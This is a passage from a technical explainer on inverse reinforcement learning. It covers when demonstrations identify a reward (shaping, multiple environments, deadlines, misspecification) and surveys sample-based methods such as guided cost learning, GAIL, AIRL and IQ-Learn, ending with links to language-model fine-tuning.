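Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the data must determine a recovered reward up to a constant if it is to give the right policy for all transition probabilities close to the original ones and for any safety limits on behaviour. A small change in the environment may cause only a small error. If each button did the opposite of its usual effect one time in ten, the agent with the shaped reward would press red in the left room 54% of the time. But the demonstrations don't limit the size of Φ, and with Φ(right) = 50 the agent would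 press red there over 99.9% of the time.

### A second environment or discount factor

One remedy is to watch someone with the same reward in a different environment. Each environment has its own inversion formula, with its own policy and value function, but both formulas must give the same reward. Setting them equal gives |S|·|A| linear equations for the 2|S| unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that if these equations determine the values up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. That constant can't be recovered, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change anyone's choices.

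Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check: the matrix of the equations must have rank 2|S| − 1. In the two rooms, watching the demonstrator before and after the rewiring gives a matrix of rank 3, as required for two states. The shaped reward is ruled out because it predicts 86% after the rewiring, while the demonstrator is still at 50%. Only constant rewards fit the behaviour both before and after.

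The transition probabilities can even stay the same if the second demonstrator has a different discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the agent would press red in the left room 60% of the time under the shaped reward, but still 50% under the true reward. In practice, the two discount factors have to be well apart, because with γ = 0.89 the figure under the shaped reward is 50.25%, and it would take about 40,000 recorded choices for that 0.25-point gap to equal one standard error.

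Rolland and colleagues checked the condition in 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and every one had the required rank of 35. The condition also held on a grid of 100 cells, both when they changed how often moves went astray and when they changed only the discount factor. These tests used known policies and transition probabilities. When the transitions are estimated, a tiny error may turn a rank-deficient matrix into one of full rank, so they also give a version of the condition with a safety margin.

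No number of demonstrators is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of the other variables and of what anyone does. Someone may enjoy sunny days, but the preference never shows in their choices because no choice affects the weather.

Such a gap may not matter for predicting behaviour. Rolland and colleagues derived a second rank condition, under which a reward recovered from two environments gives the right policy in a third even if that reward isn't unique. In a grid with wind, four demonstrators who had each faced a different wind were enough to train an optimal policy for a new one. In a model of a company that invests while its productivity fluctuates, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the necessary 799, but two environments still allowed correct predictions in a third where productivity was far more volatile.

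The researchers add that their results hold when any strongly convex regulariser replaces entropy. An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that this claim needs a qualification. With a squared penalty, an agent choosing once between rewards of 0 and 2 never takes the worse action. It would behave the same way for any gap of 1 or more, in every environment that offers this choice, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the size of the gap. Entropy avoids this problem because it keeps the probability of every action positive.

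### A known end date

A deadline can provide the missing information without a second environment. At the last step, no future rewards remain, so the odds between actions depend only on their immediate rewards. An agent in the left room at that step chooses red 71% of the time under the shaped reward, compared with 50% under the true reward. The final γᵗΦ(sₜ) in the sum of shaping terms no longer cancels, so the shaped reward gives the agent a reason to end in the right room.

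Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is enough in deterministic environments whose reward doesn't change over time. They draw a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can follow it. If every node can reach every other, a long enough horizon determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. An action that leaves the agent in place guarantees aperiodicity.

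Suppose instead that the agent must change rooms at every step and chooses only which of two doors to use. The room it ends in depends on the number of steps, not on its choices, so the leftover Φ is the same whatever it does. We therefore can't infer from the demonstrations which room it prefers.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze should use a maze that lets the mouse stand still. Their theorem doesn't directly extend to random environments, because actions there may have no effect on what happens next. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments where each state offers at least as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states.

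### Restricting the reward

We can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. In a deterministic environment, two rewards that fit the same policy differ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ. If neither reward depends on the action, this difference must be the same for every action, so Φ must have the same value in all the states that the agent can reach in one step from s. Gleave and Toyer call two states linked if they are connected by a chain of states in which each consecutive pair can be reached in one step from the same state. If all states are linked, Φ is constant, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

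The condition can fail in ordinary environments, such as a grid where every move goes to a neighbouring cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move from a white cell leads to a black one and vice versa, so no comparison connects the two colours. Adding a "stay" action connects them.

The data can contradict the assumption of a state-only reward. In the two rooms before the rewiring, the odds of pressing red in the left room would be the inverse of the odds in the right room under such a reward, because red leads to the preferred room in one case and away from it in the other. A demonstrator who presses red 70% of the time in both rooms must therefore care about which button they press.

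Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a rank condition for identifying a reward that is a weighted sum of features from a single environment. The reward is unique, including its constant, if no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term. In the investment model of Rolland and colleagues, productivity shocks make it impossible to recover an unrestricted reward exactly from two environments. Exact recovery was possible when the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of three features (sales, remaining capital and new investment), but this works only if the true reward has that form.

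The inferred reward can also be wrong if the agent follows a constraint we haven't noticed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe an agent choosing between two actions with rewards 0 and 2. It would take the better action 88% of the time, but a safety constraint limits this to 75%. If we ignore the constraint, we infer that the rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.10, instead of 2. If we account for it, any difference of at least log 3 fits the demonstrations.

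### One known reward

Economists usually remove the freedom by fixing the reward of one action. Dynamic discrete choice models, including Rust's and Hotz and Miller's, use the same equations as MCE IRL, so the inversion formula shows how this works. Suppose we know r(s,a₀) in every state for some action a₀. The formula for that action becomes

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a₀)V(s′)

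This is the ordinary equation for the value of always taking a₀, with −log π(a₀|s) added to the reward. It is linear and has one solution. Once we have V, the formula gives the reward of every other action.

Setting the reward of "doing nothing" to zero is a common choice, but it can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the shaped reward in the table is the true one, and an analyst assumes that green has zero reward in both rooms. This assumption is wrong by only 0.1, and only in the right room. But pressing green forever there repeats the error at every step, so the estimate of V in that room is wrong by 0.1/(1−0.9) = 1. The analyst concludes that red also has zero reward, when its reward is 0.9 in one room and −1 in the other, and predicts 50% after the rewiring instead of 86%.

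The calculation needs no search over rewards and no repeated planning, so it suits modern statistical tools. A classifier that predicts the action from the state estimates π(a|s). We can then find V by repeated regression on the recorded steps where the demonstrator took a₀. Each round predicts r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γV(s′) from s and uses the prediction as the new V. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates rewards with these two standard tasks. The method is sensitive to classifier error when the demonstrator rarely chooses a₀. If the true probability of a₀ is 1% and the classifier puts it at 2% in every state, the estimated rewards of the other actions fall by about 0.7 on average.

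### Scale and temperature

All of this assumes that the temperature is 1. For any other temperature the formula is

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)

As we saw in the planning section, doubling the temperature α and the reward together leaves the policy unchanged. This holds in every environment, so even the theorems that use a second environment need a known temperature to fix the scale of the reward. Setting α to 1 means that we measure rewards in units of the demonstrator's temperature.

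The scale of the reward makes no difference to an optimal planner, but it matters when we compare people. Suppose one person chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time. The fitted reward gaps between tea and coffee are 1 and 2, but the second person may be more consistent rather than have a stronger preference for tea. The scale also matters when we weigh an inferred reward against a cost measured in some other way.

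To separate the scale of the reward from the temperature, we need a difference in reward that we know independently. If a driver takes a road with a one-euro toll on 27% of days and a free road on the rest, the temperature is one euro. This holds only if the toll is the only difference between the roads and the driver values the money at face value.

Even the sign of the reward is an assumption. Multiplying r, V and α by −1 leaves the policy unchanged, so an agent that tries to do badly by the reward −r acts exactly like one that tries to do well by r. Armstrong and Mindermann made a general version of this point in 2018. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, one can't learn both the reward and the behavioural model from a single data set by looking for the simplest joint explanation. We need something beyond the observed behaviour to conclude that people usually pursue what they want.

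### When the demonstrator follows a different rule

The identification theorems assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus causal entropy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which other rules the demonstrator could follow without making the inferred reward misleading. They call a model of the demonstrator robust to another rule if it can reproduce any behaviour the rule produces, and the reward fitted to that behaviour always ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

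The results on shaping imply that the reward fitted by MCE IRL ranks policies correctly only if it equals the true reward up to shaping, redistribution over next states and a positive factor. Shaping and redistribution don't change the MCE policy, and multiplying the reward by a positive factor has the same effect on the policy as changing the temperature. So MCE IRL gets the ranking right for every true reward only if the demonstrator also maximises reward plus causal entropy. The demonstrator's temperature may differ from the one MCE IRL assumes and may vary with the reward.

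The local rule from the section on label bias, which makes an action's probability proportional to exp(Q*), is just as strict, since it is robust only to a wrong temperature. It is robust to more errors if we only want the right optimal policies. Even then, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it isn't robust to a demonstrator who maximises causal entropy, because such a demonstrator may prefer a worse action. The agent at the fork in the planning section did this, choosing the open field 93% of the time for the sake of later variety. If we applied the local rule to that agent, we would wrongly conclude that the field was the better destination.

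This all-or-nothing standard counts a slight misranking as a failure, so in 2024 Skalse and Abate measured the size of the error instead. They removed the shaping and redistribution from each reward, rescaled what remained to length 1, and took half the distance between the results. This measure is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. The plain distance between rewards would be a poor measure because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies. They concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

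The two rooms show how this can happen. Suppose the discount factor is really 0.9, but we assume 0.89. The indifferent demonstrator's coin tosses then fit any reward of the form 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which we can rewrite as

[0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′)

The bracket is a true shaping term and has no effect. The rest is a penalty of 0.01Φ(right) for every arrival in the right room. With Φ(right) = 1,000, the penalty is 10, so the fitted reward strongly favours the left room although the demonstrator has no preference. With Φ(right) = −1,000, it favours the right room just as strongly. The data permit both rewards, but the reward an algorithm returns in practice depends on how it chooses among all those that fit. An algorithm that selects small rewards would avoid these two.

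### How well the model fits people

An unrestricted reward can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so data from one environment can't refute the softmax model. A second environment makes a test possible. In the two rooms, the log-odds of pressing red in the left room plus those in the right room depend only on immediate rewards, because the values of the rooms cancel. Under the model, this sum must therefore be the same before and after the rewiring. If it changes, the demonstrator isn't following the model with a single fixed reward.

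There is little direct evidence about people. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, which found detectable differences between data from people and data generated with the standard models. Those differences show that the models are wrong in detail, but not how wrong the inferred rewards would be. The evidence from Pittsburgh taxi drivers is better and favours the models, since MaxEnt IRL predicted the drivers' routes more accurately than competing methods did. But rewards that differ only by shaping predict the same routes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the preferences inferred for the drivers were right.

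MCE IRL's worst-case guarantee on log-loss doesn't assume that people maximise reward plus entropy. It therefore supports using the method to forecast or imitate behaviour in the environment where we observed it. But the guarantee doesn't cover people's motives, or what they would do if their actions had different effects.

### Sets of feasible rewards

Another response is to assume less about the demonstrator and report every reward that remains possible. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) describes this feasible set for an exactly optimal demonstrator. In our notation, its members are

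r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − A(s,a)

where V is again free. A is zero for the actions that the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for the rest. In the softmax formula, log π(a|s) stands in place of −A(s,a). The softmax model thus reads the frequency of a mistake as a measure of its cost, whereas the optimality model learns only that an unused action is no better than the chosen one.

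The set is usually too large to list, so *Reward Compatibility* (2025) tests proposed rewards instead. Its algorithm estimates how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return under a proposed reward, and accepts the reward if the shortfall is below a chosen threshold. The algorithm explores the environment first and can then judge rewards without further interaction. In the two rooms with the original wiring, if the reward is 1 for each step in the left room and the agent starts there, the best return is 10. The coin-tossing demonstrator gets 5.5, so the shortfall is 4.5. The zero reward has no shortfall and is always accepted, so the threshold alone can't remove this degenerate answer.

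Even when every demonstrator is imperfect, their demonstrations can narrow the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues (2026) assume an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall and keep only the rewards under which every shortfall is within its limit. Suppose we know that one of the two rooms gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing, but we don't know which is which. The coin tosser falls short by 4.5 in either case, so a limit of 5 on that demonstrator rules nothing out. A second demonstrator goes to the left room 80% of the time and has a limit of 2. This demonstrator's shortfall is 1.8 if the reward is in the left room and 7.2 if it is in the right room, so the reward must be in the left room.

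Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues proved that it strictly shrinks the set if the new demonstrator has a tight enough limit and spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody else visited. They also constructed cases where their set approaches the right answer while a maximum-entropy estimator keeps a constant error. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if they do it because they share the same weakness.

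The drawback is that someone has to supply the limits. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes almost no rewards. A limit on someone's shortfall is also an assumption about how their behaviour relates to their reward, although a weaker one than a formula for the probability of every action.

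## Learning from samples when the dynamics are unknown

Exact MCE IRL needs the transition probabilities for both its backward and forward passes. Nobody can write those probabilities down for a robot arm stacking plates, but the robot can try out a policy and record what happens. The task is then to estimate from these recordings how the model's visits differ from the demonstrator's, without solving a full planning problem for every new reward.

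### Guided cost learning

In the exponential model of trajectories, the hard part of the log-likelihood is log Z. We can estimate Z from M trajectories drawn from any distribution q that gives every trajectory a positive probability:

Z = Σ_ζ exp(r(ζ)) = E_q[w(ζ)] ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ w(ζⱼ), where w(ζ) = exp(r(ζ))/q(ζ)

Here r(ζ) is the total reward of the trajectory. The importance weight w corrects for trajectories that q produces too often or too rarely. The same weights give the gradient:

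∇L ≈ (average of ∇r(ζ) over the demonstrations) − Σⱼ w(ζⱼ)∇r(ζⱼ) / Σⱼ w(ζⱼ)

If transitions are random, their unknown probabilities appear in both the model and q, so they cancel out of w. But the model is then the 2008 approximation, which overestimates the probability of favourable random outcomes.

A poor choice of q can ruin the estimate. For the driver who pays half a toll on average, the fitted weight of −0.83 gives Z = 1.62. Suppose the sampler takes the toll-free route 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The three importance weights are then 1.02, 43.4 and 18.9. In 82% of batches of ten trips, the sampler never takes a toll road and the estimate of Z is 1.02. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* warns of the high variance that such a sampler can cause. The error can also be systematic. In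 a batch with no toll roads, the estimated log-likelihood is 0.5θ − log 1.02, which increases with θ, so the search keeps raising θ as if the driver preferred tolls.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, retrained the sampler as the reward changed. The ideal q is the model distribution p itself, because every weight then equals Z and a single sample is enough. To bring q closer to p, we can minimise

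KL(q‖p) = log Z − E_q[r(ζ)] − H(q)

Since log Z doesn't depend on q, this is planning with an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, q would concentrate on the best trajectory and miss the others. In a small test with a known answer, Finn and colleagues found that they needed both the bonus and the importance weights to recover the right distribution.

Gleave and Toyer point out that a few steps of policy improvement between reward updates can be enough, because the weights correct for the remaining mismatch. Finn and colleagues added the demonstrations to each small batch of samples. This prevents the runaway in the driver example, because raising the reward of a demonstrated trajectory then also raises the estimate of Z.

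They tested the method on a real robot, using a neural network as the reward and 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each task. They compared it with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which draws all its samples from one fixed distribution.

| Task | Fixed sampler | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
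|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The robot had cracked a plate when it used the researchers' hand-written cost function for the dish task. On the pouring task, the learned policy performed much better than a policy retrained from the learned reward alone. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex skills the learned reward tends to fit only locally around the demonstrations, so such retraining often fails. Successful imitation is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right reward.

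### From a penalty on rewards to a classifier

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* shows that this procedure is equivalent to training a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples and a classifier learns to tell them from real data. Ho and Ermon instead derived a classifier from the duality between rewards and visitation matching.

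They had shown that a convex penalty on rewards becomes a convex penalty on the mismatch between ρ and ρ_demo. For their main algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), they allowed only positive rewards and set the penalty to the demonstrator's average of r − log(1−e⁻ʳ). The penalty on the mismatch is then

max over r of Σₛ,ₐ [(ρ_demo − ρ)r − ρ_demo(r − log(1−e⁻ʳ))]

= max over r of Σₛ,ₐ [ρ_demo log(1−e⁻ʳ) − ρr]

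Writing D for 1−e⁻ʳ turns this into

max over D of Σₛ,ₐ [ρ_demo log D + ρ log(1−D)]

This is the score of a classifier that takes a state-action pair and outputs a probability D that the pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon's D is the probability that the pair came from the learner.) The best classifier is D = ρ_demo/(ρ_demo + ρ). With normalised measures, its score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 log 2, where Ho and Ermon define the divergence as the sum of the KL divergences of ρ and ρ_demo from their average.

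Suppose one state has two actions, which the demonstrator takes equally often and the learner takes 90% and 10% of the time. The best classifier assigns them probabilities D of 0.36 and 0.83 of coming from the demonstrator. Its total log-loss is 1.183, compared with 1.386 for guessing, and the difference of 0.203 is the divergence. The reward −log(1−D) is 0.44 for the first action and 1.79 for the second, which encourages the learner to take the second action more often.

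The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first runs the current policy and adjusts the classifier to separate the new state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. It then improves the policy with one TRPO step on the classifier's reward. Neither step requires knowing the transition probabilities.

In a continuous environment, a flexible enough classifier could memorise the recorded pairs and give zero reward to all others. The method works only if the classifier treats similar pairs alike, which depends on the network and how it is trained.

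### What the experiments say about entropy

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks in 2016. The table shows some of their scores, all with an entropy weight of zero. Higher scores are better.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Copying actions | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running), 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
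| Humanoid (walking), 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm reaching a target), 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher, 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

With four demonstrations, GAIL matched the demonstrator on HalfCheetah, where copying the demonstrator's actions did worse than acting at random. On Reacher, GAIL did worse than acting at random, which scores −43.2.

The HalfCheetah result used only about 200 state-action pairs from four demonstrations, but training took 25 million steps in the simulator. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) notes that this kind of test keeps only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. With the full recordings, copying the demonstrated actions is competitive with GAIL.

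Theory gives some reason to prefer matching visits. Bergerault and colleagues note that, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a total error of ε in the normalised visitation measure lowers the return by at most ε/(1−γ). The same error in the action probabilities, averaged over the demonstrator's visits, can lower it by up to ε/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, the multipliers are 100 and 10,000. But errors in the action probabilities also compound into larger errors in visits, so the first bound helps only if practising in the environment makes the learner's visits accurate.

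Ho and Ermon used a positive entropy weight only on Reacher. With four demonstrations, raising the weight from zero to 0.001 improved the score from −67.2 to −32.4, a statistically significant difference, but copying was still far better. A weight of 0.01 gave −46.7. Zero was the best of the three weights with 11 demonstrations and the worst with 18. According to Torabi, Warnell and Stone's *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2019), more than 80% of Ho and Ermon's successful experiments used a weight of zero.

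GAIL's success therefore doesn't show that maximising entropy helps. With the entropy weight set to zero, the algorithm only minimises the divergence between two visitation measures. This divergence has a unique minimum at ρ_demo, so entropy isn't needed to break ties. Entropy mattered for the duality with inverse reinforcement learning, but the practical gains came from matching visits with a flexible classifier.

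Torabi and colleagues left entropy out. Their classifier compares pairs of successive states, so it can learn from recordings that don't include the demonstrator's actions, such as videos. Several policies can produce the same state transitions, for instance when two actions have the same effect, and the method doesn't choose among them. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator, whichever actions it uses.

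### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

When GAIL succeeds, its classifier is useless as a reward. The two measures match, so D is one half and every pair earns log 2. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the classifier a form from which we can extract a reward:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here π is the current policy and f is the function to be learned. The method, AIRL, trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1−D). Substituting the formula for D gives f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises the total of f plus causal entropy.

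If training ends with the policy equal to the demonstrator's, D is again one half. That requires exp(f) = π_demo, and so

f(s,a) = log π_demo(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

which is the demonstrator's advantage, provided that the demonstrator maximises reward plus causal entropy. As we saw earlier, this reward can fail when the transitions change.

To separate the reward from the advantage, Fu and colleagues wrote f as a reward for the state plus a shaping term:

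f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). If all states are also linked in the sense of the last section, g must equal r and h must equal V, each up to a constant.

This result requires deterministic transitions. With random transitions, two actions with different advantages may both lead to s′, and no function of s and s′ can equal both advantages. In that case, Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as an estimate from a single outcome, but their recovery theorem no longer applies.

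They state another theorem that does not require deterministic transitions. According to this theorem, a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator in one environment with linked states gives the right policy under any transition probabilities. The two rooms with buttons are a counterexample if the buttons are broken, so that every press leads to either room with equal chance. The rooms are linked, but every state-only reward, including those that give the wrong policy once the buttons work, explains a demonstrator who presses at random. Gleave and Toyer restrict the corresponding theorem to deterministic transitions.

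They also prove that the classifier's gradient is proportional to the maximum-likelihood gradient, but only if transitions are deterministic, rewards are undiscounted and f is already the advantage for the current reward. Nothing guarantees that f is ever an advantage during training, or that training reaches the global optimum.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Fu and colleagues learned a state-only reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. A new policy trained on that reward scored 130, while the policy copied over from GAIL scored −59. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the learned reward transferred only partly.

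When the environment did not change, AIRL had no clear advantage. With an unrestricted reward, it scored 1,840 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,643 for GAIL, but 1,239 on the ant task, compared with GAIL's 1,359. Making the reward depend only on the state lowered AIRL's HalfCheetah score to 892. All methods used the same positive entropy weight on each task, so the comparison does not measure the effect of entropy.

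### Rewards that depend on when the episode ends

Many simulated tasks end early when the agent reaches a goal or falls over. Most implementations then give no further reward, which amounts to fixing the reward of the finished state at zero. If the learned reward is always positive, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, whatever the demonstrations contain.

In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the agent starts in one state, moves to a second and from there can reach the goal or go back. The demonstrator goes straight to the goal. If the learner does the same, each of these two moves earns a reward of log 2, and going back earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal earns a total of 1.38, but moving back and forth forever earns 34.8, so the learner would stop imitating the demonstrator even though its imitation was already perfect.

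*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) finds the same problem even with an "oracle" classifier that always identifies the demonstrator's action correctly. The other common reward, log D, causes the opposite problem. It is always negative, so it encourages the agent to end the episode quickly even when it should stay alive. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but early in training the classifier easily identifies the learner, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

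An agent can look skilled without having learned anything from the demonstrator if the sign of its reward suits the task. Gleave and Toyer give the example of Hopper, a simulated robot whose episode ends when it falls. A fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping. Kostrikov and colleagues report that always-negative rewards can give good results on some tasks even without demonstrations.

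This weakens the evidence from tasks such as Hopper and Humanoid, where staying upright prolongs the episode, but it can't explain Ho and Ermon's scores on HalfCheetah, whose episodes have a fixed length. The wrong sign doesn't always prevent success either. Their published algorithm uses the positive reward, yet it came close to the demonstrator's performance when the task was to drive a car up a hill as quickly as possible.

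The remedy is to include the finished state in the comparison, because the visitation measure totals 1/(1−γ) only if we count the time after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues added this state to the data and let the classifier determine its reward. In the example, the finished state then also earns log 2 per step, so going straight to the goal is worth 69.3, while moving back and forth is still worth 34.8. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), the drawback is that every environment needs a wrapper that adds the extra state. Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes for comparing algorithms.

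Kostrikov and colleagues also cut the required interaction with the environment about tenfold by reusing data from earlier policies. The classifier then compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. Importance weights would correct this mismatch, but the method worked well without them.

### Learning without a classifier

The single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues also needs samples, but it doesn't need a classifier. It directly follows an estimate of the likelihood gradient, whereas training AIRL's classifier does so only under the conditions above.

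*IQ-Learn* (2021) removes the separate reward as well. For a fixed policy π, we can rearrange the soft Bellman equation to give the reward in terms of Q:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′), where V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s)(Q(s,a) − log π(a|s))

The paper proves that Q functions and rewards correspond one-to-one, so we can search over Q functions instead of rewards. The best policy for a given Q is exp(Q − V), where V is the log-sum-exp of Q, so we only need to learn Q. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023), which extends the method to teams of agents, lists as advantages that the loss is convex in Q and that training is not adversarial.

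Substituting this reward into the dual function from the MCE IRL derivation shows where the method gets its information. The V terms cancel along each trajectory, leaving

E[V(s₀)] − E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ(Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁))] = −E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The right side is the loss for copying the demonstrator's actions, with later steps discounted. If the reward can be anything, learning Q is therefore behaviour cloning. The transitions matter only if we penalise or restrict the reward. With a penalty on large rewards, for example, Q can be high only for actions that lead to valuable states, which gives the learner some guidance in states that the demonstrations don't cover.

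### Results from 2026

Recent work often assumes that the learner can't interact with the environment and has only recorded data. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) compares several such methods. ValueDICE matches visitation measures without interaction. Offline ML-IRL, a maximum-likelihood method, first learns a model of the transitions from additional data, which needn't come from the demonstrator. The paper's own method, DistIRL, treats the reward of each state-action pair as a random variable and compares the whole distribution of returns instead of its average.

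| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 623 | 3,236 | 2,822 |
| ValueDICE | 4,935 | 3,073 | 3,191 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 11,231 | 3,347 | 4,201 |
| DistIRL | 7,779 | 3,411 | 4,570 |
| Demonstrator | 12,175 | 3,512 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL's lead on HalfCheetah seems to come from its extra data, since DistIRL reaches 11,239 with the same amount.

The ranking changed when the researchers added random penalties for risky movements and used risk-averse demonstrators. On HalfCheetah, DistIRL scored 3,469, close to the demonstrator's 3,540. Copying scored 2,828, ValueDICE 1,259 and Offline ML-IRL 826. Copying also beat ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL on the other two tasks. Wu and colleagues explain that both methods assume a demonstrator who cares only about average returns, and that Offline ML-IRL's transition model came from data that didn't resemble the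 new demonstrations. The test suits DistIRL, which was designed for such risk-averse demonstrators, but it shows how much these methods depend on assumptions about the demonstrator.

The same paper also checks inferred rewards against something other than behaviour, which is rare. Wu and colleagues inferred rewards from 159 recordings of mice exploring an arena and compared them with dopamine levels measured in the animals' brains. Average inferred reward correlated modestly with average dopamine, at about 0.3, and dopamine is only a stand-in for what a mouse wants. The researchers don't claim that their method recovers a unique true reward.

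Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, did most of the learning before any demonstration was available. Their agent practises reaching goals that it sets for itself. Given a single demonstration, it then infers the demonstrator's goal and pursues it without further training. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of goal g is

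P(g|ζ) ∝ P(g) exp(r_g(ζ)) / Z_g

where r_g is the reward for reaching g. Z_g is large for goals that are easy to reach. Suppose two goals are equally common, and a demonstration earns 3 under the first and 2 under the second. Ignoring Z_g makes the first goal 2.7 times as likely. But if log Z_g is 2.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the second is 2.7 times as likely, because the demonstrator did much better at it than chance would explain. The 2008 method for predicting a driver's destination made the same correction.

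Wantlin and colleagues proved that an earlier approach that matches only the states the demonstrator visits can systematically misidentify the demonstrator's policy because it leaves out Z_g. In their experiments, the new method outperformed earlier methods for imitation from a single demonstration.

### Language models

Wu and colleagues list the fine-tuning of large language models among the applications of inverse reinforcement learning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Adding the token gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic and known. The 2008 and 2010 methods therefore agree, and the problem of optimism about chance does not arise.

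One common way to tune a language model to people's preferences is to maximise a learned reward minus α times the KL divergence from the model before tuning. This is planning with a reference policy π′. For a prompt x and a complete response y, the solution is

π(y|x) = π′(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

Suppose the original model has two answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the second answer's reward is higher by 2. Tuning raises the second answer's probability to 0.45 at α = 1 and 0.86 at α = 0.5.

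Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = α log(π(y|x)/π′(y|x)) + α log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation uses this to tune a model on people's comparisons without training a separate reward model.

Demonstrations of good responses provide less information. If the reward can be any function of the text so far and the next token, the calculation for IQ-Learn applies, and fitting the reward to the demonstrations is the same as training the model to copy them. Any benefit beyond copying has to come from restricting the reward or from other data.

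Even a perfect fit would determine only the total reward of each response, up to a constant for each prompt, and not how that total is divided among the tokens. AIRL's recovery theorem doesn't help. Transitions are deterministic, as the theorem requires, but it also requires all states to be linked through shared predecessors. Each text has only one predecessor, so two texts are linked only if they differ only in their last token.
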